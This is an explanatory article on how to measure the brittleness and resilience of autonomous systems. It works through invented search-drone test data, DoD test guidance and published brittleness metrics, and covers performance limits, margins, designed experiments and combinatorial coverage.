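# Measuring the brittleness and resilience of autonomous systems, from early design to operational testing

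## What brittleness and resilience mean, and why a measure was asked for

An autonomous system is a machine or program to which people delegate some decisions, within bounds they set beforehand. Examples include search drones, driverless cars, warehouse robots and software agents, all of which people supervise to some degree. Many such systems work well in the conditions their designers expected but fail abruptly when conditions differ only slightly, a weakness engineers call brittleness. Brittleness is hard to measure because tests under the expected conditions don't reveal it.

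In an invented example, a mountain rescue service is choosing between two designs of search drone, each of which has 30 minutes to find a missing walker on a square kilometre of hillside. Design A flies the shortest path that covers the ground once, and its makers wrote the route planner assuming that the aircraft stays on that path. Design B flies overlapping passes and returns to any strip its camera missed, which takes extra time in good weather. The table gives invented figures for the share of searches in which each design finds the walker in time.

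| Wind (metres per second) | 4 | 8 | 10 | 12 | 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A (invented) | 95% | 94% | 90% | 40% | 10% |
| Design B (invented) | 85% | 84% | 80% | 75% | 65% |

In winds of up to 10 metres per second, Design A is the better drone, and a buyer who stopped testing there would choose it. At 12 metres per second, it finds the walker in only 40% of searches. Gusts push it off its line, leaving gaps between the strips it searches, and the planner doesn't check for them. Design B also gets worse, but slowly enough that a crew would have warning.

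### The basic terms

A mission condition is a circumstance that can vary between missions, such as wind, visibility, loss of the GPS signal or an opponent's behaviour. The acceptance threshold is the lowest acceptable performance, which the rescue service might set at 70%. The performance envelope is the set of mission conditions in which performance meets that threshold, and the limit is the edge of the envelope. The margin is the distance between a given mission condition and the limit.

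Let P(c) be the performance under condition c and T the acceptance threshold. The envelope is the set of conditions c where P(c) ≥ T. For a condition such as wind, where performance falls as the value rises, the limit is the value c* at which P(c*) = T, and the margin at c is c* − c. Linear interpolation between the invented figures gives a limit of 10.8 metres per second for Design A and 13 for Design B. In a wind of 8 metres per second, Design A has a margin of 2.8 and Design B has a margin of 5.

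Brittleness is a rapid fall in performance when events push a system to or past the limits it can handle. A small margin, where performance starts to fall under mild stress, is a separate fault. A drone could fly safely in winds of up to 20 metres per second and crash at 21, which would make it brittle despite its large margin. Another could start to miss walkers in a light breeze but never miss many, so its margin would be small but it wouldn't be brittle. Design A is brittle and has a small margin.

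David Woods, the Ohio State University engineer behind much of this field's vocabulary, describes the boundary of a system in *Resilience as Graceful Extensibility to Overcome Brittleness* (2016) as a zone of transition, which may be crisp or blurred, fixed or moving, well modelled or misunderstood. On his account, a single number for the limit is a convention, because it depends on the chosen threshold. How much the limit moves when the threshold changes is still informative. Lowering the rescue service's threshold from 70% to 60% moves Design A's limit by only 0.4 metres per second, but moves Design B's from 13 metres per second to somewhere past 14. The limit of a very brittle system hardly moves, because performance falls through every plausible threshold at nearly the same point.

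Robustness is the ability to keep performing under disturbances that designers foresaw and modelled. Design B's overlapping passes are an example, since its designers planned for wind. Resilience is the wider ability to withstand, recover from and adapt to disturbance, foreseen or not. In *System Resilience*, an article in an online reference work for systems engineers, Brtis, Cureton and colleagues cite a professional working group's definition of resilience as "the ability to provide required capability when facing adversity". They count avoiding adversity as part of it. *The four cornerstones of resilience engineering* likewise includes adjustments that a system makes before a disturbance as well as during and after it. Testers who start recording only when the storm hits will therefore give no credit to a crew that saw the forecast and searched the exposed ridge first.

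### Four senses of resilience, and four things to measure

People often use the word "resilience" to mean only one part of this, and which part varies. In *Four concepts for resilience and the implications for the future of resilience engineering* (2015), Woods sorted these uses into four concepts and argued that each defines its own research agenda. The measurements in the right-hand column below follow from his definitions.

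| Sense | What the system does | What a tester would record |
|---|---|---|
| Rebound | Returns to its earlier performance after a disruption | Depth of the loss, and time to recover |
| Robustness | Keeps working under foreseen disturbances | Largest disturbance at which performance stays acceptable |
| Graceful extensibility | Stretches its capacity when a surprise challenges its limits | Spare capacity, and what the system does with it, under a condition nobody planned for |
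| Sustained adaptability | Keeps its ability to adapt as conditions go on changing | Success across successive changes of mission, equipment or opponent |

Measuring rebound requires timing the recovery. A tester might cut a drone's GPS signal, then record how far its performance falls and when it recovers. New Zealand's Ministry of Business, Innovation and Employment (MBIE) equates "bouncing back" with speed of recovery in its *Resilience definitions*. Brtis and colleagues list several common metrics of rebound, including the duration of recovery and the ratio of performance recovered to performance lost.

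To test robustness, the tester increases the wind until performance crosses the threshold, so controlling the size of the disturbance matters more than measuring time. MBIE describes "absorbing shocks" in almost the same way, as the amount of disturbance a system can take while it stays within critical thresholds. The invented table of wind speeds shows the results of a robustness test and contains no information about how either drone recovers.

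Woods coined the term "graceful extensibility" because "resilience" had come to mean too many things. He uses it as the opposite of brittleness. A system that has it can keep working past the edge of its envelope by bringing in new resources, responses or priorities. Suppose smoke from a heath fire, which neither manufacturer modelled, drifts across the hillside. A crew that sends the drone to hover over the one clear valley, and gets walkers' last positions from their phones, has extended what the system can do. Neither a clock nor a dial measures this well. Woods proposes measuring the risk of saturation, the state in which a person, machine or team has no spare capacity for new demands. The tester compares the remaining capacity with the capacity that present and coming events will need. Woods redefines brittleness as too little graceful extensibility to manage that risk.

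Sustained adaptability takes the longest to observe. A single day of trials cannot show whether a rescue service will still be able to adapt its drones and working habits after a third change of terrain or a fifth software update.

One score probably couldn't cover all four concepts, because a design choice can raise one and lower another. In *Practical Applications of Woods' Four Resilience Concepts*, Eisenberg gives an example from the power grid. Composite poles survive storms better than wooden ones, so they add robustness, but they cost more and make rebound harder. Averaging the two effects would hide the trade-off that the grid's owner has to decide on. The remedies also differ. Eisenberg's other examples are backup generators for extensibility, repair crews for rebound, and microgrids (small local networks) for adaptability.

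### Is brittleness only a passing defect?

Woods argues in *The Discovery of Graceful Extensibility Reframes the Pursuit of Autonomy* that better technology will not eliminate brittleness. Every system has finite resources and operates in a changing world, so every system has limits and will meet surprises at those limits. Advances move the limits outward, but people then use the improved system in harder conditions. Woods writes that he has pointed to the brittleness of autonomous systems since 1987, and that others have played it down as a symptom of immature technology, expecting better algorithms to remove it before anyone has worked out how to measure it.

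The general argument seems sound, but it establishes only that limits exist, not how steeply a particular system's performance falls when it reaches them. The disasters Woods cites in the lecture, the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003 and the collapse of the Texas energy supply, involved large organisations and infrastructure, so they are weak evidence of how steeply a drone's performance would fall. This is a reason to measure each system instead of assuming that it is brittle or resilient.

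His second finding is more relevant to testing. Systems as designed are more brittle than the people responsible for them realise, but they fail less often than their design would suggest because operators and maintainers quietly compensate for the weaknesses. A brittle machine may therefore have a good safety record because its crew is resourceful. If the crew is later cut, or has to mind four drones instead of one, the brittleness appears even though the machine has not changed.

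### What the Defense Science Board asked for

In July 2012, the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) asked the US Department of Defense for a measure. The board is a committee that gives the Secretary of Defense independent advice, and the report sets out the conclusions of a task force led by Robin Murphy and James Shields, which included Woods. The task force had found the military services spending time and money on defining "levels of autonomy", which rank machines by how much they do alone. It held that these rankings led to brittle designs because they drew attention to the computer and away from the joint work of computer and operator.

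The task force wanted designers to examine instead who relies on the machine and at which level of command, how the division of work shifts during a mission, and what the whole system gives up for each gain. For the last of these, it described five "trade spaces", each a balance that designers strike whether or not they notice.

- Fitness sets optimal performance in expected missions against resilience in unexpected ones.
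- Plans sets efficiency in carrying out a plan against thoroughness in checking that the plan still fits, and a system that leans too far towards efficiency can lock itself into the wrong plan.
- Impact concerns whether to concentrate action and decisions in one unit or distribute them over several, at the price of more coordination.
- Perspectives sets the close local view against the wide one, and a poor balance brings data overload, meaning more information than people or machines can turn into decisions in time.
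- Responsibility sets short-term goals against long-term ones, with a breakdown of collaboration as the danger.

(In the bulleted definitions in section 3.3.3, the entries for impact and perspectives appear to have changed places. The table and the discussion that follow them agree with the list above.)

The Defense Science Board described two ways the balance can go wrong in fitness, the trade space that concerns brittleness. The first comes from the mathematics of optimisation. An algorithm can be optimal only for situations that its designers understand or have modelled completely, and any gain there may come with a loss in other situations. In the invented example, Design A flies the shortest possible path because the path has no overlap, but it needs that overlap when the wind rises. The second comes from how people respond to success. A new capability encourages decision makers to work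 near the limit of what it can do, which uses up the margin that had protected them. A rescue service pleased with Design A's speed might start to fly it on windier days.

In section 3.3.3, the task force wrote that balancing fitness requires "a formal measure of brittleness", guidelines for designing more resilient human-machine systems, and ways to coordinate when surprises occur. It supplied warning signs of imbalance, but the passage contains no formula, unit or procedure for measuring brittleness.

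The task force based its case for the trade-off on briefings, site visits and its members' expertise, and wrote only that greater brittleness "may be" a consequence of optimisation. The trade-off need not hold for every design. A clumsy design can be both slow in calm air and unable to cope with wind, and a clever one might improve on both counts. But nobody can tell whether the trade-off holds for a given drone without measuring both its brittleness and its performance. The lack of a brittleness measure therefore affects more than the grading of finished products, because it also leaves the trade-off itself a matter of opinion.

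### How the request dropped out of the recommendations

The measure does not reappear in the task force's recommendations to officials on testing. Section 4.2 ends with five topics for the department's test technology programmes, and neither brittleness nor resilience is among them. The topics are defining test cases for systems whose responses vary, measuring trust that a system will interact with its supervisor as intended, making the basis of a system's decisions more apparent to users, creating realistic test environments, and using simulation.

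The executive summary comes closer to requesting a measure of brittleness and resilience, but only in its prose. In section 1.4.2, the Defense Science Board noted a need for measures and models of "system resilience/brittleness" that engineers could use early in development and later in test and evaluation. In the same paragraph, the board called for tests that detect signs of brittleness and data overload across the whole system. The list of research topics that follows again includes no such measure. In the closest item, the board asked for methods and metrics to confirm that a system will perform or interact with its supervisor "as intended", which a tester could do without testing the system near its limits.

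Murphy and Shields (2012) included part of the request as a recommendation in their June briefing slides, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*. They urged new methods for quantifying design trades, the cost of coordination, and resilience. The recommendation appears under acquisition, in advice about how the services should write requirements. Their separate list for developmental and operational testing omits it, as does the full report.

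The omission may be an editing mistake, since the summary leaves little doubt that the task force wanted the measure. But officials tend to act on recommendations, and an office could have carried out every item on the test lists and still had no way to say how brittle any system was.

### Why the same measure should serve early and late

Developmental testing is done during development to find faults and check the design. Engineers usually run it, on components, in simulators or on a test range, and they can repeat a trial until they understand it. Operational testing has real users carry out realistic missions, to judge whether the system is fit for use. In the invented case, a developmental test might fly Design A's planner through a thousand simulated gusts, while an operational test would give the drone to a rescue team at dusk to find a volunteer hiding on a real hillside.

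Both kinds of test have been hard to apply to autonomous systems. The Defense Science Board described the traditional method as repeating a trial, measuring the response and comparing it with a written specification. Software that reacts to its surroundings may reach the same goal by a different route each time, so there may be no single correct response to compare with. In 2012 the board's task force found that no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed operational testing before release to the field. Prototypes had gone into service early because of the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, and troops discovered their limits while using them.

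Early measurement is attractive because design changes cost less then. While Design A exists only as software and drawings, its makers can add overlap to the search path by changing a few lines of code, and fit a larger battery to power the extra flying. After they have delivered forty aircraft, fitting that battery would require a new airframe. Brtis and colleagues advise engineers to consider resilience throughout a system's life, but especially in the early work that leads to requirements, partly because those requirements can narrow the range of acceptable architectures.

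Early evidence is weak, however. A simulated gust is only as realistic as the wind model behind it, and the surprises that matter most are the ones the modellers left out. Late evidence is much stronger because the weather, fatigue and radio failures are real, but it arrives when the design is nearly fixed. It also measures the drone and its crew together, since operators compensate for what the drone can't handle.

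If the same measure worked in both early design and operational testing, testers could use the later results to correct the earlier ones, provided they kept the mission conditions, the performance quantity and the acceptance threshold the same. If the developers of Design A had recorded only how many metres the aircraft strayed from its line, and the rescue team later counted walkers found, nobody could tell whether the simulator had been right. If both had recorded walkers found within 30 minutes at each wind speed, and the wind limit was 13 metres per second in simulation but 10.8 in the field, they would know that the simulator had overestimated the limit by 2.2 metres per second.

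## Choosing the mission conditions and the performance to measure

Before testing, developers and users have to agree on the mission, the result to measure, the acceptance threshold, the conditions that can vary, and how far to vary each one. They should settle these in order, since each choice depends on the earlier ones. For instance, they need to know whether the mission depends on vision before they can decide whether to include fog. Tests that vary only conditions listed in advance are enough to measure robustness, and also brittleness if they go past the system's limit. Testing how the system handles unforeseen conditions requires other methods.

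### From the mission to a performance quantity

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025), a manual for US military test teams, recommends breaking a mission down until testers know what the system must do, and where, when, with whom and how. It can be hard to decide how much detail to specify. In the guidebook's example, engineers want a robot arm to avoid objects while it picks up a tool. Detailed rules may contradict each other by forbidding the arm to touch objects and also requiring it to grasp the tool. But if the engineers delete the avoidance rules as untestable, the designer may have too little to work from. The department advises engineers to state what the system should achieve, with measurable goals where possible, and to prescribe a method only where it matters.

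In the invented drone example, the performance measure comes almost directly from the mission. It is P(c), the probability of finding the missing walker within 30 minutes under condition c. Testers estimate it by dividing the number of successful searches under that condition by the number flown.

Other quantities would be easier to measure, such as the ground covered per minute or the share of photographs in which the software recognises a person. Designers need these to diagnose faults, but a drone can do well on both and still not find the walker. The mission-level measure, P(c), also reflects problems that the narrower ones miss. For example, P(c) falls if the software mistakes sheep for people, because the crew spends minutes checking each false alarm.

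A hypothetical chemical weapons detector in the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) shows the danger of measuring performance too narrowly. If the contract rewards the developers only for catching attacks, they will train the software never to miss one, and it may then raise so many false alarms that troops can't use it. Counting both missed attacks and false alarms doesn't fully solve the problem, because the developers may weigh them differently from the commanders who face the consequences.

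No single quantity covers everything the users care about. A drone that found walkers quickly by flying close over other hikers' heads would score well on P(c). Testers can record close passes separately, with their own threshold, because blending them into P(c) would let speed compensate for dangerous flying.

### Setting the threshold before the results come in

The rescue service might have chosen its threshold of 0.70 because a ground party with a dog finds 70% of walkers in the same time, so a drone that does worse would be no help. (Both figures are invented.) This reasoning should come from the users. The Department of Defense notes in its AI guidebook that developers generally cannot work out for themselves which errors are acceptable in which missions.

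In its advice on testing AI models, the Department of Defense recommends that teams specify acceptable ranges of behaviour before deployment. There is a good case for specifying them before testing too, because a buyer who has already seen a favourite design find 60% of walkers in a gale will be tempted to set the acceptable level at 60%.

### Listing the conditions and giving them ranges

In the autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense lists mission conditions including ten weather factors, terrain, background clutter such as wildlife and bystanders, opponents' actions, and the number and roles of teammates. The department estimates that the possible combinations could easily run to billions or trillions.

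A small rescue service needs a rule for shortening the list of conditions. It could keep a condition only if someone can explain how it would change the chance of finding the walker in time. Under this rule, the service would keep wind, which pushes the aircraft off its planned path, and probably drop air pressure, which varies little over one hillside. If the service records why it left out each condition, anyone investigating a later failure will have somewhere to start.

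The table shows an invented list for the search drone, with four levels for each condition.

| Condition (invented) | Usual on past searches | Levels to test |
|---|---|---|
| Wind (metres per second) | 0 to 9 | 3, 9, 12, 15 |
| Visibility | Over 1 km | 10 km, 1 km, 300 m, 100 m |
| Light | Day or dusk | Noon, dusk, moonlight, darkness |
| GPS signal | Full | Full, weak, intermittent, none |
| Ground cover | Grass or heather | Grass, heather, scrub, forest |
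| Walker | Sitting or waving | Waving, sitting, lying in the open, lying half hidden |

Each range extends beyond the usual one. To see why it should, suppose the service now flies a fuller set of trials at six wind speeds, from calm to 15 metres per second, with all other conditions as usual. The new figures, also invented, differ slightly from the first set and replace it. The bottom row gives the share of missions the service expects to fly at each speed.

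| Wind (metres per second) | 0 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design A, P(c) (invented) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.05 |
| Design B, P(c) (invented) | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.60 |
| Expected share of missions (invented) | 0.20 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.04 | 0.01 |

The service expects 95% of its missions to have winds of 9 metres per second or less, but testing only in those winds would not locate either design's limit, because that requires results on both sides of the limit. Design A is below the 0.70 threshold at 12 metres per second, while Design B drops below it somewhere between 12 and 15. It is sensible to extend the range of wind speeds tested until every design in the comparison has crossed the threshold, or until no crew would agree to launch.

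At 200 searches a year, the service would meet a 12-metre wind about eight times and a 15-metre wind about twice, so an average weighted by the expected shares would barely reflect Design A's collapse. The Department of Defense points out in the AI guidebook that a model's worst errors may fall in conditions so rare that the risk is acceptable, or at moments critical to the mission. A missing walker is in more danger in a gale than on a calm afternoon, so the rare winds probably matter more here than their share of searches suggests.

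Even spacing is a reasonable way to begin, but Design A loses 55 percentage points between 9 and 12 metres per second, and the table doesn't show where in that range the fall begins. A second round of trials at 10 and 11 metres per second would be more useful than another day of flying in calm air. The Department of Defense recommends this approach, called sequential testing, in the autonomy guidebook. Testers use the results of each round to choose the conditions for the next. The department also describes software that searches a simulation for the conditions where the output changes fastest, which can show testers where to try the real aircraft.

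### The operational design domain

The operational design domain is the set of conditions for which a developer or operator declares a system fit. The term comes from work on driverless cars, where a domain might be mapped city streets in daylight without snow. IDA, a US research organisation that works on security policy, similarly holds that using military systems will require understanding any operational limits needed to keep them dependable, such as restrictions on location or weather. The autonomy guidebook's glossary does not include the term, but the Department of Defense wants requirements to define the operating conditions under which a system will make its decisions.

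A system's declared domain can differ from its measured performance envelope. If the makers of Design A declared it fit for winds of up to 12 metres per second, the domain would include a wind in which it finds only 35% of walkers, and a crew relying on the declaration would launch it with false confidence. If the makers of Design B declared it fit only for winds of up to 6 metres per second, crews would leave it unused on many days when it could have helped.

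Testers therefore have to go outside the declared domain to measure brittleness, which concerns how a system performs when conditions exceed that domain. Suppose the makers of Design A cautiously declare a domain of wind speeds up to 9 metres per second. The declaration is sound, since performance is acceptable everywhere inside the domain, but a crew cannot use it to predict what will happen if the wind rises to 12 metres per second halfway through a search.

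A domain defined by a separate range for each condition can also include combinations that the system can't handle. A drone may cope with a 9 m/s wind or the loss of GPS, but not both together. Finding such cases requires tests that combine conditions.

### Designed experiments

In a designed experiment, testers choose combinations of conditions in advance so that they can separate the effect of each condition from the effects of the others. They fly these combinations in random order where they can. Otherwise, the windy trials might all fall at the end of the day, and testers couldn't tell whether the wind or the crew's tiredness had caused the failures.

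The smallest useful test design varies two conditions, each at two levels. Suppose Design A uses GPS to correct its drift and estimates its position from camera images when the signal fails. The invented results below show how often it finds the walker.

| Design A (invented) | GPS working | GPS lost |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Wind of 9 metres per second | 0.90 | 0.30 |

Each problem alone lowers performance by 0.05. Together they lower it to 0.30, rather than the 0.85 expected if their effects added up, because gusts blur the images that the drone needs when it has no GPS. Statisticians call this an interaction: the effect of one condition depends on the level of another. Its size is the effect of wind without GPS minus the effect of wind with GPS: (0.30 − 0.90) − (0.90 − 0.95) = −0.55.

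The design also needs fewer flights than varying one condition at a time. With ten searches in each of the four cells, testers can use the same 40 flights to compare 20 windy searches with 20 calm ones, and 20 searches with GPS against 20 without. Varying one condition at a time would take 60 flights to make two comparisons of that size, and would leave the 0.30 cell empty.

In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense centres its advice on designed experiments, within an eight-step plan. Testers find out what the stakeholders care about, break the system and mission into parts, set up a cycle of repeated testing, and list all the inputs and outputs. They then allow for what they cannot control, plan how to handle the data, lay out the table of tests, and analyse the results. Allowing for what they cannot control is awkward in a hillside trial, because the team may have to wait for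 a wind of 12 metres per second and so cannot run the tests in a fully random order. The Department of Defense (2025) also emphasises designed experiments in its guidance on modelling and simulation, both for checking simulations and for analysing their output.

They have a weakness, though, because testers fly at 6 and 9 metres per second and assume that performance at 7.5 lies somewhere in between. In the AI guidebook, the Department of Defense accepts this assumption for most physical systems, because their behaviour changes smoothly and engineers already know the exceptions, such as the sudden changes near the speed of sound. Software that has learned from examples may not behave so smoothly. Its failures can be scattered through the range instead of concentrated at the edge, and no theory predicts where they will occur. For example, the drone's image recognition might work at noon and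 at dusk but miss an orange jacket against bracken at one angle of the sun.

The department warns that designed experiments tend to make the behaviour of such software look more predictable than it is. It suggests measuring average and worst-case performance separately, and finding the worst cases with adversarial tests, in which testers use each result to look for a worse one. The warning reflects the consensus of test specialists, and its importance will vary between models. Where it applies, the system fails under some conditions inside its performance envelope, so a single wind limit would describe the envelope badly.

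### Combinatorial coverage

Six conditions at four levels each make 4⁶, or 4,096, combinations. At half an hour a search, flying each combination once would take 2,048 hours. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) developed combinatorial coverage to measure how much a smaller set of tests includes. Coverage is the share of all possible combinations of two or more conditions that appear in the tests. For pairs, it is the number of different pairs of levels in the tests divided by the number possible.

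There are 15 ways to choose two conditions from six, and each choice has 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of levels. That makes 240 pairs, such as "strong wind with no GPS" and "fog with forest". Each search has one level of every condition, so it covers 15 pairs. Covering all 240 therefore takes at least 240 ÷ 15 = 16 searches.

In fact, 16 searches are not quite enough. To cover every pair in 16, no pair could occur twice, so any two searches could share the level of at most one condition. Each level would appear in four searches, so every search would share its wind level with three others, its visibility level with a different three, and so on through all six conditions. That would require 18 other searches, and there are only 15. The true minimum is a little higher than 16 but still far below 4,096. Covering every combination of levels for three conditions takes at least 64 searches, because there are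 1,280 combinations and each search covers 20.

Coverage depends entirely on which levels someone chose to list, so a set of tests can reach 100% without including a strong wind. A pair also counts as covered after a single search, which is too few to estimate a probability well. If the true chance of success is 0.70, even 20 searches under identical conditions give an estimate with a standard error of √(0.70 × 0.30 ÷ 20), or about 0.10. With that much error, 20 searches could not distinguish Design B's 0.72 at 12 metres per second from the threshold.

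Testers therefore have to divide their flights between covering many conditions and repeating a few. A reasonable approach is to use a covering set first to find combinations that cause trouble, then run a designed experiment with many repeats on the few conditions that turn out to matter. The Department of Defense favours breadth in the autonomy guidebook, noting that repeating the same conditions reveals some of the system's variability but does not characterise it across the situations the system could meet.

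### How the choices go wrong

A mission can fail often even when one of its components is very accurate, so it is a mistake, though a common one, to treat the component's accuracy as the mission's success rate. Suppose the drone's software recognises 98% of the walkers who appear in its photographs, in any wind (an invented figure). At 12 metres per second, Design A still finds only 35% of walkers, because gusts leave gaps between its strips and most walkers never appear in a photograph. The chance of finding a walker is the chance of photographing them in time multiplied by the chance of recognising them, so the chance of photographing them in time is about 0.35 ÷ 0.98, or 0.36.

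The error shows when the two quantities diverge, for example when a software update raises the recognition score but the crews find no more people than before. The Department of Defense lists related symptoms in the autonomy guidebook, including integrated systems that fail although every component works, and estimates that are too high because testers gave each component ideal inputs. A tester can look for the problem early by plotting the component's accuracy and P(c) against the same condition. If accuracy stays flat while P(c) falls, the component measure doesn't capture whatever causes the fall.

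Copying the ranges from past missions is a less obvious mistake. A rescue service's flight log covers only the weather in which crews decided to fly. If the old drone was useless in winds above 9 metres per second, crews left it on the ground on windier days, so strong winds will hardly ever appear in the log, even if they are common. The expected shares in the invented table could have this flaw. Callout records would be a better source because they include the searches that crews made on foot.

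Missions also change. The Department of Defense describes an aircraft designed to use GPS for surveillance in a minor conflict and later needed in a major one, where an enemy blocks the signal. Its other example is a ground vehicle designed for well-marked American roads that later has to drive in Britain, on the other side of the road, or where there are no markings. In both cases, ranges based on the original mission would not have included the later conditions.

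During testing, the sign of copied ranges is that every result lies above the threshold. The tests have then not reached the system's limit, and testers should widen the ranges before concluding that the system performs well. Once the system is in use, the sign is that failures cluster at values beyond the last one tested. The service can watch for this by logging the conditions of every search and counting how many searches fall outside the tested ranges.

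Testers who vary only one condition at a time miss more than half of the possible pairs of levels, even though the method feels like good scientific practice. Starting from a baseline with all six conditions at their usual levels, they would change each condition to its three other levels, which takes 1 + 6 × 3 = 19 searches and covers 105 of the 240 pairs, or 44%. The other 135 are all the pairs in which both conditions differ from the baseline. These pairs matter because a bad night on a mountain tends to combine wind, darkness and poor visibility. In its autonomy guidebook, the Department of Defense asks testers to assess each threat alone, the combined effects of threats and the interactions among them.

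The drone then fails repeatedly in the field, and nobody can explain why from the test report because the drone passed under each condition separately. Crews may blame bad luck or a faulty aircraft. Before accepting either explanation, an investigator should list the pairs of conditions present in each failed search and check which pairs were tested. If the failures repeatedly involve untested pairs, the next trial should test those pairs first.

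## Measuring how sharply performance falls near a limit

A buyer who averages the trial results over the expected missions will choose Design A, but one who looks at the results between 9 and 12 metres per second will probably refuse it. Both calculations are correct and use the same six wind speeds, so a test report needs more than one figure. The position of the limit and the margin measure robustness, and the slope of the curve at and beyond the limit measures brittleness. None of these figures measures whether the system recovers afterwards.

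### Six measures, worked for the two drones

The table uses P(c) and the threshold T of 0.70 as before, and wᵢ is the share of missions the rescue service expects at the tested wind speed cᵢ. All values come from the invented trials.

| Measure | Formula | Design A (invented) | Design B (invented) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over expected missions | sum of wᵢ × P(cᵢ) | 0.907 | 0.829 |
| Limit | the c* at which P(c*) = T | 10.1 m/s | 12.5 m/s |
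| Margin in a 9 m/s wind | c* − 9 | 1.1 m/s | 3.5 m/s |
| Steepest fall | largest [P(cᵢ) − P(cᵢ₊₁)] ÷ (cᵢ₊₁ − cᵢ) | 0.183 per m/s | 0.040 per m/s |
| Worst case, 0 to 15 m/s | smallest P(c) in the range | 0.05 | 0.60 |
| Share of that range inside the envelope | length where P(c) ≥ T ÷ whole length | 67% | 83% |

Each limit is calculated by assuming that performance follows a straight line between tested speeds. Design A drops by 0.55 between 9 and 12 metres per second and has to drop by 0.20 to reach the threshold, so its limit is 9 + 3 × (0.20 ÷ 0.55), or 10.1 metres per second. Design B's limit is 12 + 3 × (0.02 ÷ 0.12), or 12.5 metres per second. Design A would find about eight more walkers than Design B in every hundred expected missions, but its performance falls more than four times as fast near its limit.

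The average gives rare winds so little weight that Design A would still score 0.892, well ahead of Design B, even if it found nobody in the two strongest winds. The limit doesn't show how far performance falls once the wind exceeds it. A drone that slips from 0.71 to 0.69 as the wind passes 10 metres per second has the same limit as one that drops to zero at that speed.

A crew about to launch will find the margin more useful, but only if they also have a wind forecast. Design A's margin of 1.1 metres per second is enough in a steady wind, but not if the wind tends to rise by 2 metres per second during a search.

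Performance may fall most steeply while remaining acceptable. For example, a drone's performance could drop from 0.99 to 0.80 between two wind speeds and then hold steady, without ever becoming unacceptable. Since brittleness concerns falls at or past the limit, testers should look for the steepest fall only in intervals that contain the limit or lie beyond it. This restriction makes no difference here, because each drone's performance falls fastest in the interval that contains its limit.

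The worst case depends heavily on the range of wind speeds. In winds of up to 9 metres per second, Design A has the better worst case, 0.90 against 0.79. If the range extends to 12 metres per second, Design A's worst case falls to 0.35, below the other design's 0.72. The share inside the envelope also depends on the range. If the testers had counted winds of up to 30 metres per second, the shares would shrink to 34% and 42%, because neither drone could work in the added winds.

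That last measure has the advantage of still working when several conditions vary together. Design A's wind limit, for instance, changes when it loses GPS. A straight line through its two earlier results without GPS crosses the threshold at about 3 metres per second. This estimate is rough because it uses only two points, but a crew that knew only the figure of 10.1 would be badly misled.

### How far to trust a slope

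A slope calculated from trials is an average over the gap between two tested conditions. The true curve must be at least that steep somewhere in the gap and may be much steeper. If extra flights at 10 and 11 metres per second gave Design A invented scores of 0.88 and 0.50, its steepest measured fall would become 0.38 per metre per second, twice the earlier figure, although the aircraft is the same. Its estimated limit would move only from 10.1 to 10.5 metres per second. Slopes for two systems are therefore comparable only if testers spaced the conditions in the same way.

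The other difficulty is that chance affects the measured slope. With n searches at each of two wind speeds, where the success rates are p₁ and p₂, the standard error of the slope is √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n] divided by the gap between the speeds. With 20 searches at each speed, Design A's steepest fall is 0.18 with an error of 0.04, and Design B's is 0.04 with an error of 0.05. The service could be confident that Design A collapses but couldn't say whether Design B gets worse at all. Cutting Design B's error to 0.01 would take about 490 searches at each speed, which is more practical in a simulator. Spacing the speeds 1 metre per second apart instead of 3 triples the error, because the gap is the divisor. A tester who picks the largest of five noisy slopes will also tend to pick one that chance has exaggerated.

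A more reliable measure is the loss in performance at a fixed distance past the limit. At 2 metres per second beyond its own limit, Design A's performance has fallen from 0.70 to 0.34, and Design B's from 0.70 to 0.62. Crews can also use this measure to see how far performance falls if the forecast is wrong by that much, which is something they want to know.

### Hardness and ductility

Engineers had tried to define brittleness formally well before the Defense Science Board asked for a measure. *Brittle System Analysis* (Bush, Hershey and Vosburgh, 1999) compares a high-performing system whose performance drops steeply with a lower-performing one whose performance declines gently. It borrows its terms from materials science. Stress is the amount by which a condition exceeds its specified tolerance, and brittleness is the ratio of hardness, the level of performance within tolerance, to ductility,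 the level of performance outside it.

To apply this to the drones, take winds of up to 9 metres per second as the tolerance and average each curve on either side of it. Design A has a hardness of 0.94 and a ductility of 0.41, which makes its brittleness 2.3. Design B has 0.84 and 0.71, which makes 1.2. A drone that performed equally well in every wind would score 1. (Bush and colleagues also describe the ratio as one of two areas under the curve. The areas depend on how wide the two ranges are, so averages are easier to compare.)

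The ratio has no units, and because it averages over many trials, it is less affected by chance than a slope is. But the maker can change it without changing the aircraft, by declaring a different tolerance. If Design A's maker declared a tolerance of only 6 metres per second, the good results at 9 metres per second would count as performance outside tolerance, and the brittleness would drop from 2.3 to 1.6. The ratio also can't distinguish sudden failure from gradual decline. A drone that works perfectly through the first half of the out-of-tolerance range and then fails completely has the same ductility as one that declines steadily to zero across the whole range.

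Bush and colleagues then weigh the two qualities by how often each matters:

Utility = P[within tolerance] × hardness × value of normal operation + P[outside tolerance] × ductility × value of operation outside tolerance

With the invented mission shares, a buyer would have to value a search in strong wind about 4.8 times as much as an ordinary one to prefer Design B. Some rescue services might well accept that figure, because a gale puts a lost walker in greater danger.

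Their model of a single component is less convincing because it assumes that brittleness improves performance within tolerance. A component with brittleness b multiplies the performance it receives by 1 + b while conditions stay within tolerance, and by 1 − b × e when they don't, where e is the average overshoot. If p is the probability of staying within tolerance, the expected output is the input multiplied by 1 + b[p − e(1 − p)]. With an average overshoot of 2 units, a brittle component increases expected performance if conditions stay within tolerance more than two-thirds of the time. The model can show what follows if efficient components are also sensitive, but it doesn't provide evidence that they are.

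Researchers who chained two components in a simulation found that performance was best with the more brittle one last, where it had less chance to damage the other's work. They also point out that early failure is preferable in a communications network, because a packet lost near its destination has wasted the whole journey. The best position for a brittle component seems to depend on the consequences of a late failure.

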